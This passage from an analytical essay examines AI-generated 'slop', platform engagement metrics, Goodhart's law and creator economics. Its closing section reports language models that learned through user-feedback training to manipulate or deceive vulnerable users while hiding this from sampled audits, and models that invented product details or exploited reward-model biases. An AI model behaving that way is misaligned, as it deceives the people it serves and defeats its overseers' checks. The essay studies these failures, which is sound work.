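AI labels can also lower belief in accurate material. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of UK adults rated content as less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label had limited effects beyond that. Earlier researchers worried that people would assume unlabelled content was human-written and trust it more. If so, labelling some deepfakes could make people more likely to trust the many that platforms fail to label.

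*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, summarizes other experiments on disclosure. In one set of 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, people trusted work less after learning that AI had helped make it. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they believed AI had made them. Research on the "Replicant Effect" finds that people distrust AI-written text when they think they are reading a mix of human and AI writing. Most social media feeds mix the two, so people may also suspect honest human creators.

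In all of these experiments, researchers told people something about AI. They did not test whether weeks of scrolling past slop have the same effect. A platform could test this by hiding AI-generated posts from a random group of users for several months, then asking them and other users to sort real photographs from fakes. If slop erodes trust, the users who kept seeing it should mistake more of the real photographs for fakes.

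### How Reddit users describe slop

Li and Banks studied what people mean when they complain about slop. They collected 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop" between January 2023 and October 2025. These came from six forums, including r/youtube, r/aifails and r/FacebookAIslop. Li labelled the ideas in each post and grouped the labels into themes, which Banks then reviewed. A post could belong to several themes:

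| Theme | Posts and comments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 (59%) | Merged bodies, cruelty to animals, plots that make no sense, false claims |
| Platforms pushing it | 110 (21%) | Repetitive feeds, controls that don't work, suspicious numbers of likes |
| Resistance | 103 (20%) | Blaming creators and executives, blocking channels, cancelling subscriptions |
| Entertainment | 80 (16%) | Enjoying the videos, or missing the older internet |

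Visual mistakes, such as extra limbs, were the most common complaint, appearing in 108 posts. Moral objections appeared in 92, many of them about videos of suffering animals or children. Better image generators would fix the extra limbs, but the videos would still be cruel. Another 35 posts objected to the content just because a machine had made it. One person conceded that even the Elsagate videos had "artistry and effort" by comparison.

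Some users reported harm to other people. One wrote that their parents had watched AI-generated advertisements, stopped taking prescribed treatments and fallen for several scams. The study could not verify such accounts.

The percentages do not represent the public, or even Reddit as a whole, because people who like an AI video have little reason to call it slop, and some of the forums exist to mock AI mistakes. Even so, 68 of the 516 posts expressed enjoyment. Some users called the videos funny or cute, and one wrote, "This is the AI slop that I want."

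### Artists on image platforms

The best evidence about human creators comes from natural experiments, in which AI arrived suddenly in one part of a market but not in another, so researchers can compare how the two parts changed.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, examined a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022 the marketplace began allowing AI-generated images, except in categories where brand names created legal problems. Those categories served as the comparison. In the markets that allowed AI:

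- The number of active sellers rose by 88%, but the number selling only human-made images fell by about 23%.
- Sellers added 78% more images each month, although they added about 800 fewer human-made ones, a drop of roughly 13%.
- Total sales rose by 39%, while sales of human-made images fell substantially.
- The variety of images rose by 28% to 35%.

Buyers gained more choice, and the marketplace sold more, but many human artists left. Production grew faster than sales, so each image was less likely to sell. In some niche markets, AI images replaced almost all new human work. Goldberg and Lam estimate that the quality of new images rose by about 2%, but they measured quality by predicted sales, which is weak evidence of artistic merit. According to Stanford GSB, they do not think their findings justify banning AI images.

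Human artists who earn nothing from individual pictures can also lose viewers' attention. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, a platform for anime- and manga-style art. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators who did not adopt AI as a main tool uploaded less, and viewers bookmarked illustrations less often. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs characters who look the same from one panel to the next.

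However, artists who upload less to a site may be withholding work rather than making less. In November 2022 the art site DeviantArt introduced an image generator and by default allowed it to train on members' work. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found that digital artists who did not use AI then posted 21% fewer works there than expected, based on posting by craft artists such as jewellery makers. The digital artists did not post less on Instagram, so they were apparently keeping their work away from the generator, either as a protest or to prevent imitation. The quality of the work they did post stayed the same, and Lin found no evidence that AI art had drawn viewers away from them.

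Artists who adopted AI on DeviantArt posted 55% to 60% more, so a platform can receive more pictures even while the people whose work helped train its generator withdraw.

There is less evidence about what artists earn. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* compares US artistic occupations that are more exposed to language models with those that are less exposed. It finds little sign of falling earnings through 2023 and mixed evidence on employment. That period ended before most of the AI video boom, and exposure to language models may not reflect how much an illustrator competes with image generators.

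### Self-published books

Almost anyone can publish an e-book on Amazon, so AI-written books reached readers quickly. Reimers and Waldfogel found that monthly releases nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025 (*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, 2026). They ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 randomly selected titles and found that the share with AI-generated text rose from roughly zero in 2022 to 30% in 2023 and more than 60% during 2025. Amazon disputes the growth in releases but would not share its own figures, according to FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026).

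The average AI book had fewer readers and lower ratings than the average human-written one, but there were so many AI books that readers still ended up with more moderately popular books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. The abstract of a newer version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the increase only as modest.

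Their model infers a book's value from how many people use it, so a reader who bought an AI-generated book by mistake and regretted it would count as having benefited. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to the company but does not tell buyers about it.

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced established authors, who have released more books since 2023. But an author can publish more and earn less from each book. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues matched the full text of 14,419 mostly self-published novels to daily sales. Novels with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but earned 11% of the revenue. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

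Chakrabarty and colleagues compared what books earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. Between 2023 and 2025, average earnings for books with no AI text fell in seven of eight genre groups. They rose by 35% in the group that includes fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared last. One would expect this if AI books were taking income from human authors, but genres also become more or less popular for other reasons, and earnings rose in only one group.

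The paper's comparison of growth in books with growth in revenue is less informative. The number of books in the sample grew 38-fold in three years, while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. But the sample begins with books published in January 2023 and the book count is cumulative, so it would have grown 13-fold even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter.

### Training language models on popular posts

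Material that people post to attract attention can end up in the data that developers use to train new models. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether highly engaging posts make a language model worse. They used posts from Twitter and defined junk in two ways.

Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and a combined total of more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by whether they were superficial or sensational, and agreed with human reviewers 76% of the time.

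The researchers gave four small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, additional training on either junk or comparison posts. They then trained all of them briefly to follow instructions and tested them. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B under the engagement definition:

| Test | No Twitter training | Long, unpopular posts | Short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
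| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy on a personality test (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The quality definition had smaller effects. On the science questions, the model scored 67.7 after junk and 76.6 after better posts.

Xing and colleagues tested length and popularity separately because short posts might teach a model to give short answers, and most of the wrong answers to the science questions involved skipped reasoning. Choosing posts only by popularity lowered the science score by 16.6 points compared with unpopular posts, while choosing only by length lowered it by 10. Popularity apparently had its own effect, though length mattered more for long texts and harmful instructions.

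The damage was hard to undo. After further training on instructions with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the model still scored about 17 points below its original level on the science questions. Critiques from a stronger model improved its reasoning, but its own critiques did not.

The experiment shows that training on a narrow set of tweets can harm a small model, but not that AI slop is harming the models people use. The posts date from 2021 to 2023, so people probably wrote most of them, and developers normally mix and filter their training data. When only 20% of the posts were junk by the engagement definition, Llama scored 71.2 on the science questions, almost the same as with none. The personality scores are even weaker evidence, since the supposedly good posts also raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7. A more realistic test would add different amounts of actual AI slop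 to a normal training mixture and use larger, newer models.

### The argument from consumer demand

Many people like this content, and it can be condescending to assume that they shouldn't. According to Li and Banks's summary, Kommers et al. argue that slop can meet demand for very specific or personal material that human creators can't make enough of. Cheap tools also let people take part who otherwise couldn't. The stock-image marketplace gained about 940 active sellers a month, and Garilao built a large YouTube audience without a studio.

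The stock-image study is the best evidence for this view, because buyers could see which images were AI-generated and bought them anyway. Book sales are weaker evidence, because none of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied disclosed any AI text. Still, eight AI-heavy titles under one author name brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's commission, so they evidently appealed to many readers. Views of a Facebook image are weaker evidence still, because viewers paid nothing and some thought the pictures were real.

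Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of human-written book releases stayed stable, so AI books were mostly an addition, and readers had to search through more titles. Books therefore don't fit well with the argument that AI material may only replace equally empty content. Defenders can support that argument by pointing to spam that predates generative AI, such as the Elsagate videos.

Amazon could test how much demand for AI-written books would remain if buyers knew AI wrote them. It could label a random selection and compare their sales, refunds and repeat purchases with those of unlabelled ones. The estimated benefit to readers would be much more convincing if buyers didn't care about the label, but if sales collapsed, much of that benefit would have depended on buyers not knowing.

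Social media platforms could let a random group of users turn AI content off for a month, then ask whether they wanted it back. Viewing figures alone don't show whether users want AI content. Some of the Reddit users still saw slop after clicking "not interested" hundreds of times, and a platform may have counted many of those appearances as views.

The most useful measure of the effect on creators would be the total income of the same people over several years, including those who gave up. From DeviantArt's records alone, artists would have appeared to be producing a fifth less, but they were still posting as much as before on Instagram. Tax records could show whether a stock photographer who left the marketplace found other work or just earned less.

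## The cases compared: when chasing a metric harms the audience

The eight cases differ in who does the optimizing and in what the metric misses.

| Case | Metric | What makes the material | Who or what selects | People's part | Who earns | What the metric misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook image Pages | Reactions, comments, shares, views | Image generators | Operators copy hits; the Feed spreads them | Large, though some posting is automated | Operators, Meta | Whether viewers think the picture is real |
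| AI-written news sites | Visits, ads shown | Language models | Google Discover and search | Small once the site is running | Site owners, ad sellers | Whether the story is true |
| Children's videos before generative AI | Views, watch time | Studios, stock animation | Producers; search and autoplay | Large | Producers, YouTube | Whether the child is frightened |
| AI videos for toddlers | Views, watch time | Script, picture, voice and music generators | Creators; recommendations | Small, often with no checking | Creators, YouTube | Whether the child learns anything, or something dangerous |
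| TikTok accounts | Views, followers | Video generators | Operators; the For You feed | Moderate | A minority of operators, sellers of tools | Whether the video is false or degrading |
| AI news channels on YouTube | Clicks, watch time | Language models, synthetic voices | Operators; recommendations | Moderate, sometimes with hired actors | YouTube; operators' income is mostly unconfirmed | Whether the event happened |
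| AI songs played by bots | Plays | A music generator | Michael Smith, who set the plays himself | Large | Smith and his partners | Whether anyone listened |
| Models trained on the metric | Clicks, simulated votes | The trained model | Training software | People choose the metric and the final version | The companies and their advertisers | Whether the text is true or useful |

In every case, people chose the metric or decided to pursue it, and in most cases they also did some of the selecting. The metric changes the model itself only in the last row. Nobody's income in any row depends directly on whether the audience was better off.

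### Four ways a metric can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can diverge from its goal when it is optimized. These often occur together, so a case can fit more than one category.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. The metric equals the goal plus random noise, so an item with a very high score is probably good but probably also lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are likely to be better than average, but the best player may well be shorter. Copying a viral TikTok video carries the same problem, because the original may have owed some of its views to chance. Meta had this problem too, since some of the winning ads in AdLlama's training data owed their success to luck. Choosing by score still helps on average, and Manheim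 and Garrabrant point out that no inexact metric can avoid the effect.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches a range where the usual relationship between metric and goal breaks down. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its readings no longer predict damage as they usually do. AdLlama's reward model gave high scores to repetitive text unlike the ads it had learned from. Both children's cases also fit, because producers who look for the longest viewing times may end up making videos for toddlers, whose watch time is a poor measure of quality. The Facebook images became more extreme as operators copied one another, until some of the engagement came from people who found them ridiculous.

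Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric without advancing the goal, as when a teacher changes a student's grade without teaching the student anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version for language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. This may be why AdLlama began writing ever longer ads, although Meta's researchers did not establish the cause. Similarly, a false title on an AI news video attracts clicks without improving the video.

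Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. If the platform's payments create the problem, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. The Facebook Pages that chased Meta's bonus, the ad-funded news sites, the TikTok accounts and the AI news channels run for profit all fit this pattern. The closest match to cobra breeding is the TikTok operator who told a 35-second story twice to reach the one-minute minimum for payment.

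Some operators have other goals and don't need the platform to pay them. Scammers on Facebook, for example, used a Feed that selects for engagement to find victims. Manheim and Garrabrant class this behaviour under Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it.

Smith's use of bots is also an example of the cobra effect, but it differs from the other cases because his streaming numbers were false. A streaming service that counted only human listening would have paid him nothing. When a toddler watches a misspelled alphabet song for ten minutes, the watch time is accurate, so better fraud detection would not change it. YouTube would need another way to measure what the child got from the video. Smith's scheme also harmed musicians rather than listeners, who did not have to hear his songs.

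### When more drafts help readers and when they hurt

An invented example shows how the same method can help readers in one situation and harm them in another. Suppose a producer generates *n* drafts of an article and publishes the one with the most click appeal. A draft's click appeal is *C* = *V* + *B*, where *V* is its value to the reader and *B* is its bait. All three follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero, and *V* has a standard deviation (SD) of 1.

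1. Find how far the best draft stands out. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution with SD 1. It is approximately *m* = (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 1.54 for 10 drafts and 3.24 for 1,000.
2. Multiply *m* by the SD of *C* to get the winning draft's expected click appeal.
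3. Multiply that by Cov(*V*, *C*) / Var(*C*), the average change in reader value for each extra point of click appeal. The winner's expected value to the reader is therefore *m* × Cov(*V*, *C*) / SD(*C*).

In the first case, bait is independent of value and also has an SD of 1. Then Cov(*V*, *C*) is 1, Var(*C*) is 1 + 1 = 2, and SD(*C*) is 1.41, so the winner's expected value is 0.71*m*.

Suppose bait has an SD of 2 and a correlation of −0.8 with value, so the drafts with the most bait tend to be the worst. The covariance of value and bait is −0.8 × 1 × 2 = −1.6. Cov(*V*, *C*) is then 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, Var(*C*) is 1 + 4 − 3.2 = 1.8, and SD(*C*) is 1.34. The winner's expected value is −0.45*m*.

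| | Click appeal, best of 10 | Click appeal, best of 1,000 | Reader value, best of 10 | Reader value, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bait, SD 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Bait with SD 2, correlation −0.8 | 2.1 | 4.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

The click figures are nearly the same in both rows, so a producer who looked only at clicks could not tell whether the extra drafts helped or hurt readers.

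A mild conflict between bait and value is not enough to harm readers. When bait has a standard deviation of 2, extra drafts make readers worse off only if the correlation between bait and value is below −0.5. If bait varies no more than value does, choosing the most clickable draft never lowers the expected value to readers, whatever the correlation.

In the example, a value of −1.4 means that the article is worse than a typical draft, not that reading it did harm. The example also assumes that readers never learn to avoid the producer and that the producer publishes only one draft, whereas many operators publish everything and let the recommender choose. The correlation of −0.8 is invented and would be hard to measure for real articles.

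The normal distribution matters too, because it makes extreme errors very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result depends on how often the metric is wrong by a huge amount. If the error is normal and independent of the goal, stricter selection keeps helping, as in the first row. If large errors are more common and the goal has an upper limit, the expected value of the selected items can rise at first and then fall back to the average. With such errors, even a metric with a 0.9 correlation to the goal may become counterproductive for anyone who keeps less than the top 49% of items. At 0.99, the limit is about 14%, still far above the 0.1% kept by a producer who publishes the best of 1,000 drafts.

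El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to want whatever they have already seen. They tested 100,000 settings of the recommender with a measure that underestimated this habit. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction, but the setting that did best on it gave a satisfaction score of 986, when the highest available was 56,539. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence about any real platform.

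### Creators who choose between quality and clickbait

In the example, the mixture of bait and value is fixed, but real creators adjust it to whatever the platform rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game with the following assumptions:

- Two or more creators each make one item and choose how much quality, *q*, and how much clickbait, *g*, to put into it.
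- Both raise engagement, but clickbait is the cheaper way to do it.
- Quality makes the item better for the user, and clickbait makes it worse.
- The platform shows the user the most engaging item that is still worth their time. If no item is, the user leaves.
- A creator earns 1 if the platform shows their item, minus the cost of making it.

In the simplest version, engagement is *q* + *g*, and the cost is *q* + *γg*, where *γ* is below 1. The user's benefit is *q* − *g*/*t* + *α*, where *t* is the user's tolerance for clickbait and *α* is what they would get from an item that took no effort. Immorlica and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, in which no creator can gain by changing only their own strategy.

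In the model, items with more clickbait also have more quality, at least when all users are alike, because a creator who adds clickbait has to add enough quality to stop the user from leaving. If *t* and *α* are both 1, an item with 3 units of clickbait needs at least 2 units of quality, and one with 5 units needs at least 4. An item with up to 1 unit of clickbait needs no quality, and much AI slop roughly fits this description.

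The researchers checked this result against survey data on tweets, using the apparent anger of the tweet's author as a proxy for clickbait and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement. This only weakly supports the result, because likes are an engagement metric and people may like a tweet because it is angry.

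Less obviously, when all users are alike, making clickbait harder to make lowers the average quality of what they see. Creators still need clickbait to compete, and the more effort it takes, the less they have left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, so that creators don't waste effort working them out.

By the same logic, generative AI could raise quality by making clickbait easier to produce, but users would not necessarily benefit. If clickbait takes no effort to produce, creators keep adding it until the item is barely worth the user's time, and the user gets no benefit. If the platform recommended items at random, creators would make no effort, but the user would still get *α*. Whenever *α* is positive and all users are alike, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than random recommendations would.

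When users differ in their tolerance for clickbait, either ranking by engagement or ranking by quality can do better. In some of these cases, ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators divide the audience into small groups and invest little in any of them. A platform could then increase engagement by ranking by quality instead, but it would first need a way to observe quality.

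The model fits professional video makers better than slop producers. It assumes that users know before they open an item whether it will be worth their time, so nobody can deceive them. Toddlers and people who believe that an invented Holocaust victim was real do not have that knowledge. The model also assumes that each creator makes only one item, whereas slop producers rely on making hundreds.

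Two newer models include generative AI. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), every creator can use the same AI model, and the platform pays a fixed sum for work that passes a threshold. At equilibrium, no creator strictly prefers to work by hand, and some use AI even though they are not paid. If this holds outside the model, YouTube cannot eliminate AI videos just by refusing to pay for them. In *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026), one creator's good work improves the AI tools that rivals use. Creators may then all make little effort, or the market may never stabilize. The digital artists who posted less on DeviantArt after it introduced an image generator behaved somewhat like these creators.

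### When people watch more than they want to

Users in the clickbait model leave as soon as an item is not worth their time, but real people often keep scrolling when they would prefer to stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to eating potato chips at a party. A host who sees the empty bowl may refill it, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

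Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2". After each item, there is a probability *q* that system 2 still wants more (this *q* is unrelated to quality in the previous model). There is also a probability *p* that the item hooks system 1, in which case the user continues whatever system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". An item is worth *v* on average while system 2 is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes is worth *W*. The expected results of a session are:

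- Items watched: 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Net benefit: (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each covers the items that the user wanted, and the second covers those they watched only because they could not stop. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

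As the content becomes harder to resist, sessions get longer and the user gets less from them. At 0.9, a visit would have a net benefit of −4, so the user stops coming. Engagement on the platform therefore rises steadily and then collapses.

Long sessions can also be a good sign. If *p* were 0 and *q* were 8/9, the user would again watch nine items, but with a net benefit of 9 instead of 1. A platform cannot tell these two cases apart from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform sincerely wants to make its users happy, so even a platform that isn't greedy can make this mistake.

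The model assumes that users can predict how much they will benefit from a visit. Toddlers can't, so a parent has to decide for them whether to quit, as did the mother who took YouTube off the family iPad.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether what people engage with on Twitter differs from what they prefer on reflection. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

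| Engagement ranking compared with newest first | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

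Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking selected, so engagement was of some use as a proxy for what they wanted. For political tweets, however, they preferred the newest ones to those the ranking selected. Twitter as a whole was therefore a little like the first row of the drafts example, where selection helps, while its political tweets were more like the second.

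Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets per person by what participants said they wanted. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so asking people what they want is not a complete solution either, at least if part of the aim is to reduce political hostility.

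The audit covers one moment on one platform and did not examine AI-generated posts. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It is still better evidence than the models because it compares real rankings with what the same people said they wanted.

### Where the misalignment lies

AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. In most of these cases the generator did what the operator asked, as AutoBait's did when it wrote clickbait, though people sometimes describe AI slop as an example of misalignment.

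On one view, the misaligned optimizer is the whole system of platform, payment and operator. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) similarly looks beyond algorithms to the online environment and business practices that make metric failures worse. Elsagate is the best evidence for this view because it happened without generative AI, so a misaligned generator was not needed.

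The opposing view is that when a model is trained on a metric, the fault lies in the model itself. In an example from El and Zou, the original model wrote a sales pitch for a watch case that did not mention its material. After training with text feedback, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention this and no operator had asked the model to invent a material.

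*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could therefore easily miss the manipulation.

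One way to decide between the two views is to give the same model an honest instruction and see whether the problem disappears. If AutoBait's operators had asked for a careful article about moles, their model would presumably have tried to write one. The same goes for the models behind the Facebook images, the news sites, the toddler videos and the TikTok and YouTube accounts. These models can still make mistakes, such as misspelling the names of states, but those mistakes did not come from training them to get more views. Smith's song generator had even less to do with the harm, which came from his bots. All these cases fit the first view.

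It is reasonable to expect a generator to refuse to make a fake medical warning, even if a customer asks for one. A model that complies may be misaligned with its developer's rules or with the public interest, but it fails by not refusing the request rather than by pursuing clicks.

In most settings, El and Zou's models belong among the harmful cases, because training made them less accurate even though they were instructed to stay faithful to the source. Baidu's headline model belongs there only in the version without a factual check, which the company never showed to the public. AdLlama might belong there too. Jiang and colleagues treat each click or lack of one as a small piece of human feedback, and the model learned to get more clicks, as Meta intended, but it is unknown whether it also learned to mislead people.

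Two systems are harder to classify. Larry, the TikTok marketing agent, changes its next posts according to past results, but its underlying model stays the same. Deleting its notes and instructions would remove whatever it had learned. The recommenders do contain models trained to predict engagement, and they are involved in nearly every case. Those models may predict clicks well, in which case the fault lies in the company's decision to rank by their predictions. The company can change that decision without retraining the models, as X did when it lowered the weight given to a reply.

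The two kinds of fault need different remedies. Meta and YouTube can make slop less profitable by changing what they pay for and recommend, whichever generator the operators use. Those changes would not fix a model that has learned to invent product details. Its developer would have to change what the training rewards, as Baidu did by adding a factual check, or return to an earlier version.
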